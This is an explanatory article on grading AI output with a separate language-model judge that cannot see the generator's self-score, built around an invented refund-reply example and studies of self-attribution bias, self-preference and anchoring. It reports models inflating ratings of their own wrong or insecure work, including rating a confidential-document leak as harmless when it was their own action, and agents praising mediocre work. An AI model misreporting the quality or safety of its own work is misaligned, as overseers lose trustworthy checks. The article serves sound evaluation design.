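# Grading AI output with a separate language-model judge that cannot see the generator's own score

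## What a separate, blind judge is

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. An LLM judge, or judge for short, is a language model that receives a piece of text with grading instructions and returns a score, a choice or a verdict. The text usually comes from a generator, which is another language model or another run of the same one. Some systems also have the generator grade its own output, and that grade is called its self-score. A separate, blind judge runs outside the generator's conversation and grades the text without seeing the self-score.

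### Why people use a model to grade

A computer can check some output without any judgment, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with an answer key or by running tests on a piece of code. A reply to an angry customer has no answer key. Hundreds of different wordings could work, and a bad reply can share nearly all its words with a good one. This is a problem for older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that such measures do poorly on open-ended material.

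People can grade open-ended material, and their judgment remains the standard, but human grading is slow and expensive. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts judges somewhere between people and code. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable but rejects valid answers that its author did not foresee. A judge can grade free-form text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and someone has to calibrate it against human graders. Judges can be much faster than people. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a judge and a group of human annotators graded summaries of 522 support cases on the same three yes-or-no questions, and the judge was about 15 times faster.

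*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the approach LLM-as-a-judge and was the first systematic study of it. GPT-4 graded chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and its choices agreed with human votes often enough that the paper proposed using it in place of human graders.

Three years later, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls LLM judging the default way to evaluate text at scale. Its use has also spread beyond benchmarks. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that filter content and decide whether a draft needs another revision. The grade determines what such systems do next, so a wrong grade affects more than a ranking.

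### The example: one reply, two model calls

An online shop might use a language model to answer its customers. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The generator drafts a warm, well-written reply that promises the refund within two days and, as instructed, adds a self-score of 9 out of 10. But under the shop's policy, refunds can take up to ten days. A second model call (one request to a language model, with its own input and output) decides whether the reply goes to the customer or waits for a human agent.

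The shop is invented, but its arrangement resembles real ones. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system that answers customers on its own and hands them to human agents when confidence is low.

The second call is useful because the generator's own score, the 9, may be too high. An engineer at Anthropic who had AI agents build web pages and applications reported that the agents confidently praised their own work even when a human observer could see that it was mediocre. The tendency was strongest on matters of taste, where no test could show that the praise was wrong. A customer reply involves both taste and fact, and the 9 in the example is wrong on the facts.

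### Ways of grading

Li and colleagues write the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is a candidate output and R is the result. The two common forms differ in how many candidates the judge is given.

In pointwise grading, n is 1. The judge reads the kettle reply alone and gives it a score, such as 5 out of 10, or a verdict, such as "do not send". In pairwise comparison, n is 2. The judge reads one draft that promises the refund in two days and another that promises it within ten, and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues pointed out a weakness in each method. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs. Single scores avoid this problem but can miss small differences, and they are likely to shift when the developer changes the judge.

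The shop needs pointwise grading because it has one draft and must decide whether that draft is good enough to send. Even if it had two drafts, comparing them wouldn't settle this, since the better one can still make a promise that the shop won't keep.

A rubric is the set of written criteria by which the judge grades. Rao and Callison-Burch, who borrow the concept from educational testing, also include a description of each level of performance. One criterion for the kettle reply might be "The refund period in the reply matches the policy," answered yes or no. Others could use an ordered scale (tone, from 1 to 5) or unordered categories. A holistic rubric produces one overall score, while an analytic rubric has the judge score each criterion independently. With a single overall score, the warmth of the reply can make up for the false promise. Anthropic's guide has a similar case, in which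 an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The rubric there covers whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up. Ordinary code checks the shop's records to see whether the refund went through.

A reference answer is a known good answer that the judge can compare with the output. In the kettle example, it might be an experienced human agent's reply to an earlier complaint of the same kind, with the correct refund period in it. Zheng and colleagues tested reference answers on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was shown had misled it.

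### What the second call might receive

A judge without tools for looking things up can use only its training and its context, which is the text that the developer's software passes to it with the call. For the kettle reply, that text might include any of the following.

- The task: the customer's message, together with the refund policy that the reply has to follow.
- The reply itself.
- The rubric.
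- The self-score, 9 out of 10.
- The generator's reasoning, such as a note that the customer is upset and a quick refund would calm things down.
- The author's name, either as a product name or as a phrase like "your own draft".
- Earlier verdicts. If a previous draft failed, its score may travel along with the new one.

In practice, a judge needs at least the task, the reply and the rubric, and Kapetanovic and colleagues gave exactly these to the judges in their baseline condition. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared four ways for a model to review a finished text. In the one that provided the least information, the reviewer received the text and a standard review prompt, but not the instructions that had produced the text. This would be too little for the kettle reply, because a judge without the policy cannot tell that two days is wrong.

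The other four items concern where the reply came from and what someone already thinks of it. They often reach the judge without anyone deciding to include them. Kapetanovic and colleagues list some of the ways this happens: a score stays attached to a draft as a tag after the draft is revised, an earlier stage passes its label to later ones, or a round of self-evaluation remains in the context. The easiest thing for a developer to pass on is the transcript, which Anthropic defines as the complete record of a run, including reasoning and intermediate results. In the shop example, the transcript includes the score of 9.

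### Separate, different, blind

When developers describe a judge as "independent", they may mean any of three things.

A judge is *separate* if it runs in a new context that does not contain the generator's conversation. It is a *different model* if the generator and the judge are not the same language model. It is *blind* if its context leaves out earlier scores or the identity of the author, and since a judge can be blind to one and not to the other, the word needs a complement: blind to what? The shop could set up its second call in any of these ways:

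| Second call in the shop | Separate context | Different model | Blind to the self-score | Blind to the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator continues its own conversation and gives a verdict right after its 9 | no | no | no | no |
| The same, but the software deletes the 9 first | no | no | yes | no |
| The same model starts afresh, with a prompt that contains the reply, the 9 and the words "you wrote this" | yes | no | no | no |
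| Another company's model reads the full transcript, with the generator's name at the top | no | yes | no | no |
| The same model starts afresh with only the task, the reply and the rubric | yes | no | yes | yes |

The second, third and fourth rows each have one of the properties without the other two. Such setups also exist in practice. LangChain's *Grading rubrics*, the documentation for a toolkit for building AI agents, pairs an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with a grader running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The models come from different companies, but the grader reviews the agent's transcript, so it would see any self-score the agent had written there.

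The last row also exists as a product. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide to one of Anthropic's services, describes a writer that drafts a research brief and a grader that checks it. After every draft, the platform starts a new grader on the same model as the writer, with the same tools but without the writer's reasoning. In the published run, the grader sent the brief back twice, the second time because it cited a press release where the rubric required a company's annual or quarterly report. Nowicki and Bhat also consider simply giving the rubric to the writer. They agree that this helps the writer aim better, but the writer is then still grading its own work. It reports a pass whenever it judges that it has passed, and it does not go back to compare quotations with the source.

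A developer can hide the self-score from a judge inside the generator's conversation by deleting a number. Hiding the author is harder there, because a chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked with who produced it, and the reply sits in a turn marked as the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) treats this as implicit attribution, as opposed to an explicit statement such as "you wrote this", and finds that implicit attribution affects a model's ratings much more. A judge that is the same model as the generator therefore needs a separate context to be blind to authorship, but a separate context doesn't guarantee that blindness. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges in fresh contexts and found that adding a label, "your own selection" or "another language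 model", was enough by itself to change their scores.

### Two errors, and what hiding a number does to each

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value on a later judgment. In the classic demonstration, which Kapetanovic and colleagues retell, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65. In the shop, the 9 is the anchor, and Kapetanovic and colleagues found that earlier scores in the context shifted the ratings of most of the judges they tested.

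Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above output of equal quality from other models. The definition specifies equal quality because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. Zheng and colleagues, who called it self-enhancement bias, saw signs of it in two of their three judges but had too little data to be sure.

A developer can keep a judge from anchoring on the generator's self-score by leaving that score out of the judge's context. This does not reduce self-preference, which does not depend on the score. Removing the author's name may not eliminate it either. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, point out that leading models can tell their own answers from those of others without any label. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, showing or hiding the models'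 names changed the bias by only about eight percent. Researchers disagree about how much true self-preference there is. Chae and colleagues found practically none under blind grading when the judges assessed lists of ready-made story elements, which carry no writing style. That result is consistent with the idea that judges respond to familiar style, but also with the more sceptical view that earlier studies mistook better answers for favouritism.

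In the kettle example, a fresh copy of the generator that isn't given the generator's own score of 9 can't be influenced by it. But the copy may still score the reply too high because the phrasing matches what it would have written.

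## Moving the grading out of the generator's conversation

The shop can get a grade in three ways. With same-turn grading, the generator writes the reply and its score in one response, which is how the kettle reply got its 9. With later-turn grading, the software prompts the generator for a score after the reply is finished, in the same conversation. The third way is to copy the reply into a new context, where the model receives it as text from a user and nothing marks it as the model's own.

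The same model can grade an identical reply in each case, and only the reply's position in the conversation changes.

### One patch, three positions

Khullar and colleagues tested whether an output's position in the conversation affects its rating, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released by August 2025. Their main test used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software with tests that show whether a proposed code change, or patch, fixes each bug. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. A model wrote a patch and rated its correctness in the same response. The researchers also had the model rate that patch both as its own previous turn in a conversation and as a user's proposed patch in a new context. The rating criteria were the same in all three cases.

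Three other datasets dealt with risk. One contained patches with security flaws, another had 200 ready-made situations in which a computer-using agent encounters phishing emails and similar hazards, and the third simulated an office where an email assistant can leak confidential documents.

To compare the correctness ratings with the test results, Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple reading. Pick one patch at random from those that passed the tests and one from those that failed. AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with ties counting half:

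AUROC = P(r_pass > r_fail) + ½ P(r_pass = r_fail)

A rater that always rates passing patches above failing ones has an AUROC of 1, and one that rates at random has an AUROC of 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Out of every 100 pairs of a passing and a failing patch, GPT-5 therefore put about 1 in the wrong order in the new context, 8 in the later turn and 11 in the same turn.

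Models also judged insecure patches to be safer, and approved them more often, when the patches appeared in their own turn. The most extreme cases came from an email simulation, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

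### Why bad work gains the most

Khullar and colleagues found that when GPT-5 graded its patches in its own conversation, its ratings of wrong patches rose more than its ratings of correct ones. This uneven increase lowered the AUROC. A uniform increase would do less damage. If every rating rose by two points, the order of the patches and the AUROC would stay the same, and the developer could raise the pass mark by two.

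Part of this may be arithmetic, since a patch that already has a 9 can gain only one point, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. A bias towards the model's earlier choice would change little when the patch is correct, because the evidence also supports that choice, but it can outweigh the evidence when the patch is wrong. Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work, but other experiments suggest that such a bias exists.

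Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city and then let them change their answer, often after advice from a fictitious second model. The researchers sometimes left the first answer visible in the conversation and sometimes replaced it with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. When the researchers inserted a wrong answer to a very easy question, the model usually corrected it, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw.

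*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from outside. This blind spot rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Forcing the output to continue with a word such as "However" led models to correct more of their errors, which suggests that they had the necessary knowledge but weren't using it.

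Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different budgets of hidden reasoning before it rated insecure patches, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This makes sense if the bias comes from the patch's place in the conversation, because the extra reasoning still happens in a conversation that presents the patch as the model's own work. Longer reasoning did weaken the bias in some cases, and the researchers suspect this was because it made the conversation less like the one in which the model had produced the work.

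### Why tests on stored examples miss the bias

Developers often check a judge on stored examples with known answers, many of them written by people or other models. Self-attribution bias can be almost invisible on such examples. When Khullar and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 patches written by GPT-5 and presented them as Sonnet's own turn, Sonnet's ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn formats, as good as GPT-5's ratings from a new context.

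A developer who ran only this test would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a new context and set the pass mark accordingly. Once the model started rating its own patches, more bad patches would pass than the developer expected from the test.

This comparison isn't conclusive by itself because it changes both the rater and the origin of the patch. But Khullar and colleagues also tried many pairings of writer and rater, and the inflation occurred mostly when both were the same model. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the wording of the new-context prompt makes any rater stricter.

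The pattern has exceptions. Ratings still shifted in the 200 computer-use situations, which were all ready-made. On ready-made essays about ethical questions, the average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 2.42 points harsher (Gemma 3 27B). The experiments also used simple prompts and short conversations, so they don't show how large the bias is after hours of agent work. The shop would have to test its judge on replies its generator has just written, in the setup it plans to use with customers.

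### Does a fresh reviewer find more errors?

The AUROC figures show that a model ranks patches better in a new context. Better ranking doesn't imply that a reviewer in a new context will find more errors, and the evidence that it will is weaker.

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents almost always checked their finished solutions in the same context, for example by running tests they had written, but they detected only 61.43% of the wrong ones. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the checks in a new context, so these figures don't show how much of the problem comes from the conversation and how much from the difficulty of the tasks.

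Song compared reviews in a fresh session with reviews in the original conversation and found no clear difference. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script with 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its findings that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

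The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but that advantage came from one of three runs. Song later averaged over the runs and excluded one set of same-session records, because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The difference would still have been significant with that set included, so the conclusion depends on whether to exclude those doubtful records.

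The result was clearer for second reviews. When the model reviewed its work again in the same conversation, with its first review still visible, F1 was 21.7%, significantly lower than in the fresh session. Even this comparison is confounded, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones were in English.

These results are weak evidence against a benefit from separation, because the errors were inserted deliberately, whereas self-attribution bias concerns a model's own unintended mistakes. Still, they should lower expectations of what an empty context can do alone. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a checking system for long tasks, attributes the advantage of a same-model verifier largely to what the developer adds: competing attempts to compare, a particular claim to test, and checks learned from earlier failures. Song's fresh reviewer had only the text and a general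 checklist.

### A separate evaluator can still be lenient

The Anthropic engineer whose agents had praised their own mediocre work moved the grading to a separate evaluator agent. The evaluator was still lenient because it was also a language model, and tended to grade language models' output generously. In early runs, it would find a real problem, decide the problem was minor, and approve the work anyway. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

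Using a separate evaluator let the engineer tune the grading. Over several rounds, they read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with, and changed its prompt. They found it far easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

In one comparison, the full system and a single agent each built a program for making retro video games from the same short request. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the full system's game was playable. This is encouraging, but the improvement can't all be credited to the evaluator. The full system also had a planning agent that turned the request into a detailed specification, and the system cost over 20 times as much to run.

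It is also unclear whether this evaluator was blind to the generator's self-assessment. The generator had instructions to assess its own work at the end of each stage, before handing it over, and the agents communicated through files. The engineer does not mention whether the self-assessment went into a file that the evaluator read. The evaluator did know the generator's plan, because the two had negotiated what each stage should deliver before any code existed. Anyone copying the design should keep the self-assessment where the evaluator's tools can't open it.

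In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the /goal command lets a user state a condition, and the agent works until the condition holds. After each turn, a second model, which Anthropic describes as "a fresh model rather than the one doing the work", decides whether it does. Anthropic also explains that the software sends this model the conversation so far, which includes any claim by the agent that everything works perfectly.

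### When the generator's own model is good enough

Lyu, Li and colleagues make a case for leaving the grading to the model that did the work. In October 2026, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, described how they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to split tasks into parts and hand the parts to copies of itself. Training of this kind needs a score for each part. Before a copy starts work, the parent writes a rubric with a weight for every criterion. The rubric then stays frozen, so that the parent can't fit it to the result. Afterwards, another call to the same model applies the rubric. An unfinished part scores zero, and a finished one scores

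s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where each c is the score on one criterion, from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1.

Without further training, the model's rubrics were only moderately useful. Lyu and colleagues improved them by running the same part several times, checking which attempts had succeeded, and rewarding rubrics that scored the successes above the failures. They tested the method on a crafting game in which a program can verify every part. Agents that learned from the model's own scores completed 74.84% of the tasks, compared with 73.10% for agents that learned from the rubrics and scores of Kimi, a far larger external model.

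That gap of 1.74 points is hardly larger than the standard deviations between training runs, which were 1.41 and 1.11 points. The percentages also measure how well the agents performed after training, and only indirectly how accurate the scores were. The small model's scores seem to have been at least as useful as the large model's once the small model had learned from verified outcomes. That learning took about 367,000 automatic checks. No program can verify whether a reply to an annoyed customer was good, so the shop would need people to judge the replies. Lyu and colleagues tested only one model, on two artificial benchmarks.

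Their result doesn't support same-turn grading either, because the experiment didn't test whether a model can grade fairly in the middle of its own work. The scoring happened in a new call, with criteria fixed in advance, although that call received a record of the steps the copy had taken. The experiment suggests that a judge need not be a different model.

A more practical objection is that some generators don't need a judge. When the Anthropic engineer switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.6, the generator could reliably handle many tasks alone that had previously needed the evaluator, which made the evaluator unnecessary overhead for those tasks. The evaluator still helped with tasks at the edge of the generator's ability.

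For example, suppose a judge stops 60% of bad replies and mistakenly stops 10% of good ones, roughly the rates at which the agents in Luo and colleagues' study flagged wrong and correct solutions. If 300 of the shop's 1,000 replies are bad, the judge stops 180 bad replies and 70 good ones. If a better generator writes only 10 bad replies in 1,000, the same judge stops 6 bad replies and 99 good ones. The shop's staff would then spend nearly all their checking time on good replies.

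### What to pass on, and what it costs

A sensible rule for the new context is to include what a reviewer needs to check the work and leave out the generator's assessment of it. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for its grading service, similarly explains that the grader uses a separate context so that the main agent's implementation choices don't influence it.

It is less clear whether the judge should see the original request, because knowing what the author was asked to do might make a reviewer more forgiving. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had three models from Google and OpenAI review the same 30 texts with and without the request. Leaving it out raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two weaker reviewers and lowered it by 0.2 for the strongest. Song did not test whether these differences were more than chance, and they are too small to justify hiding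 the request where the judge needs it. The shop's judge may need more than the customer's message and the refund policy. For example, if the customer had agreed to a replacement earlier in the chat, the shop could tell the judge so in a one-line fact about the order.

Khullar and colleagues note that the failures they found are relatively easy to avoid by moving the whole transcript and the action into a new context. This addresses self-attribution bias, but the judge would still see any self-score in the transcript.

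When software asks a follow-up question in the same conversation, the model can reuse its KV cache, the stored intermediate results for text it has already processed. Moving the grading to a new conversation also gives up this reuse, so the model has to process the text from the start. There is usually much less text to process, though. Song puts a typical working session at over 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a fresh review at about 5,000, so the fresh review can take less computation.

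Grading takes more time and money when the judge does more than read. In Nowicki and Bhat's example run, the grader opened every web page the brief cited, and three rounds of writing and grading took almost 13 minutes. Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* gives figures for a later version of the Anthropic engineer's system, which built a music program. The first evaluation took 8.8 minutes and cost $3.24, compared with just over two hours and $71.08 for the build it checked. The shop's judge would only have to read a complaint, a refund policy and a short reply, so the shop would pay for one brief extra model call and the customer would wait slightly longer.

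## Keeping earlier scores out of the judge's prompt

A new context starts empty, and the shop's software fills it. If the software copies in everything it has stored about the kettle reply, it includes the generator's score of 9. The judge then reads that score along with the complaint, the refund policy and the reply before giving its own score.

People have trouble ignoring a number they have been shown. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the number shifted people's estimates even though they could see it was random. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too early. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that later studies found such effects in court sentences, negotiations and property valuations, even when people knew about the bias, had expertise or had good reason to be accurate.

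### What examiners do when they can see the first mark

The closest human equivalent of the shop's problem is a disputed exam result. A second examiner re-marks the candidate's written answers, and the exam board has to decide whether that examiner may see the first marks.

In 1979 Roger Murphy had two senior examiners re-mark photocopies of the same 200 exam scripts. Half still carried the original marks and comments, and the other half were clean. When the examiners could see the original marks, their own differed from them by 2.74 marks on average, and the correlation was 0.94. On clean copies, the average difference was 5.51 marks and the correlation was 0.87. These figures appear in *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), a report by Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Ofqual also cites a 2007 comparison in which the average difference was 0.67 marks when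 examiners could see the first marks, and 1.97 or 2.16, depending on their seniority, when they couldn't.

Visible marks raise agreement, but agreement doesn't show that either mark is right. If the first examiner overlooks a mistake and the second follows the first, they agree on the wrong mark. But a comment in the margin can also point the second examiner to something they would have missed, and then the agreement is justified. Murphy's figures fit both explanations, but they do mean that agreement is a poor measure of quality when one grader has seen the other's work. Ofqual cites two studies in which senior examiners monitored juniors while seeing the juniors' marks, and this appeared to overestimate the juniors' accuracy.

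Ofqual then ran a trial to find which method gives the most accurate mark. Thirty-two senior examiners re-marked scripts from three exam papers. They first reviewed scripts with the original marks and comments visible, and later marked clean copies from scratch, including copies of scripts they had already reviewed. Pairs of examiners also compared the marks they had separately given to clean copies and settled their differences by discussion. Ofqual estimated each script's true score as the average of all the marks individual examiners had given to clean copies.

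The blind pairs did best. They matched the estimated true score exactly on 28% of scripts and came within two marks of it on 86%, compared with 18% and 74% for the original marks. The sighted review came second, five or six percentage points behind. A single blind re-mark did worse than the sighted review.

This counts against the assumption that blind grading is always more accurate. The comparison should even have favoured the blind marks, because each one was part of the average that Ofqual used to estimate the true score. Ofqual suggests that a lone blind marker adds small new errors, for example by misreading part of an answer. A sighted review also combines two opinions, the first examiner's and the reviewer's, whereas a single blind re-mark discards the first. Accuracy was highest when Ofqual used two opinions, both blind.

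### The same text with and without an earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on language models. They had in mind a system that scores drafts from 0 to 5, accepts those with at least 4, and sends the rest back for revision. They wanted to know whether the score from a failed round affects the score in the next round.

They used 20 texts, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote them with instructions to be competent but not exceptional, and the researchers replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor. The texts stayed the same throughout, and only the prompt changed:

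- The baseline prompt contained the task, the text and the rubric.
- The revision prompt added that the text was a revision.
- The earlier-score prompt added an attempt number, the note that this was a revision, and a "prior score".

The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, so it always looked like a failing grade. Eight models graded each text with each prompt 100 times at four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

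An independent judge would have given the same average score in all three conditions. The table compares the earlier-score prompt with the baseline:

| Judge | Change in average score (0 to 5) | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
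| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For the first seven models, the 95% interval for the change in score lies entirely below zero, though only just for Gemma and the 70B Llama. Claude's interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, so its average depends a lot on which texts the researchers happened to choose. The two increases in acceptance at the bottom could easily be due to chance.

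Many of these texts scored close to 4 on the five-point scale, so a drop of 0.41 was enough to fail them. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 on average, and those in the other three task categories by about 0.3.

### Does the number matter, or only its presence?

Before a language model writes a digit, it computes a probability for each digit it could write. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined these probabilities for GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, chosen because the effect there was large. With the baseline prompt, the score had a 93% chance of starting with a 5 and otherwise started with a 4. With an earlier score in the prompt, the chance of it starting with a 4 was practically 100%.

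It made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the judge started from the earlier score and adjusted, 1.0 should have pulled the grade down further than 3.9. It looks more like the judge treats any failing score as a sign that something is wrong with the text. On another text, a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's grade by about 0.27.

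These are single texts, and the other models' results don't settle the matter. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the first pattern, and the two larger Llamas showed no real shift. The researchers don't claim a general mechanism, which seems right. The difference still matters for the shop, because the generator's 9 will raise the grade if judges move towards whatever number they see, but might do nothing if they only react to signs of an earlier failure.

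### Telling the judge to ignore it

An alternative to removing the score is to tell the judge not to use it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on the summary. They also tried a prompt that required the judge to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring.

| Prompt | Score without an earlier score | Score with an earlier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
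| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning to disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised the grade both with and without an earlier score in the prompt, so the gap between the two conditions stayed about the same. With an earlier score, the grade rose from 3.82 to 4.04, and without one it rose from 4.25 to 4.50. Because 4.04 is just over the pass mark, a developer who looked only at the third column would probably think the warning had worked. The warning did remove the influence of the earlier score's size. GPT-4.1 now gave nearly the same grade whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9, but it still graded the text lower than when it had no history.

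Nobody has established why these remedies failed. With step-by-step analysis, a likely reason is that the model reads the earlier score before it writes the analysis, so the score can bias even a careful analysis by affecting which faults the model emphasizes. Even with a warning, the judge still reads that the text has already been reviewed, so the prompt isn't equivalent to one without an earlier score.

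This failure also occurs outside grading. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini and other models on questions that came with misleading hints. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint was enough to prevent the bias. Collecting hints from different angles worked better, but a team with only one self-score has no such collection.

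### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on data from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. A small model had classified 441 messages as compliant, drifting from the declared campaign, or prohibited. People had then labelled the same messages, and by their labels the small model was right about half the time.

The first test used the 222 messages that the small model had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when its prompt left out the small model's label, and 11.3% when the prompt included it. Even without the label, GPT-4.1 repeated the small model's exact mistake on 65.8% of these messages, so anchoring did not cause most of the shared errors.

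For the second test, the researchers took the 219 messages that the small model had classified correctly and attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one. It switched to the attached label on 17 of the 167 messages that it had classified correctly without one.

The warning helped here. With it, accuracy in the second test was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown, although with step-by-step analysis accuracy still fell from 68.0% to 62.6%. In the first test the warning helped only partly, and corrections still dropped from 29.7% to 22.5% when the wrong label was visible. The paper does not explain why a warning should work better for labels than for scores. One possibility is that a small bias shifts any average score but changes a label only when the message is already close to the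 boundary between two classes.

Every label the judge saw in these two tests was wrong. The tests therefore show that the judge depends on earlier labels and how much harm a wrong one does, but not whether a judge would do better or worse overall with the small model's real labels, half of which were right.

### A high self-score remains untested

The generator's 9 is very different from the prior scores in this experiment, which were random, always below the pass mark, and presented as if they came from a previous evaluation. The 9 is high, comes from the author of the text, and may carry some information about quality. The earlier-score prompt also included an attempt number, so the measured effect is not purely the effect of a score. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a further test with the same layout and an irrelevant number.

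No published experiment appears to have tested how seeing a generator's high self-score affects a separate judge's grade. The natural guess is that it would raise the grade. In the compliance test, GPT-4.1 moved towards labels that were neither high nor low, which suggests that a judge can follow an earlier verdict, whatever that verdict is. But a judge might also discount a generator's praise of its own work, and if judges change their grades mainly in response to signs of failure, a self-score of 9 might have little effect.

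The shop doesn't need to wait for an answer before leaving the score out of the prompt. Doing so takes no effort, whereas both prompt-based remedies made the calls longer and neither worked reliably. The only real argument for passing the 9 on is that it might contain useful information, and the shop can use that information in other ways.

### Scores that the judge produces itself

A judge can also anchor on its own earlier scores. If one call asks for scores on accuracy, policy and tone, in that order, the model has already written the accuracy score when it scores policy.

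Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries on four criteria in a single response. Its scores for coherence (whether the sentences hang together) and consistency (whether the facts match the article) had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because the experts gave nearly every summary a high mark for consistency, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly. But a correlation of 0.979 would mean that GPT-4's second score added almost no information to the first. In another test, GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed somewhat less well with the experts' when it scored coherence third or fourth rather than first.

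Newer models have a related problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the criteria in a prompt, and the average score on one criterion moved by as much as 0.80 on a five-point scale. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion they tested. Their experiment can't separate the influence of earlier scores from that of a criterion's place in the list.

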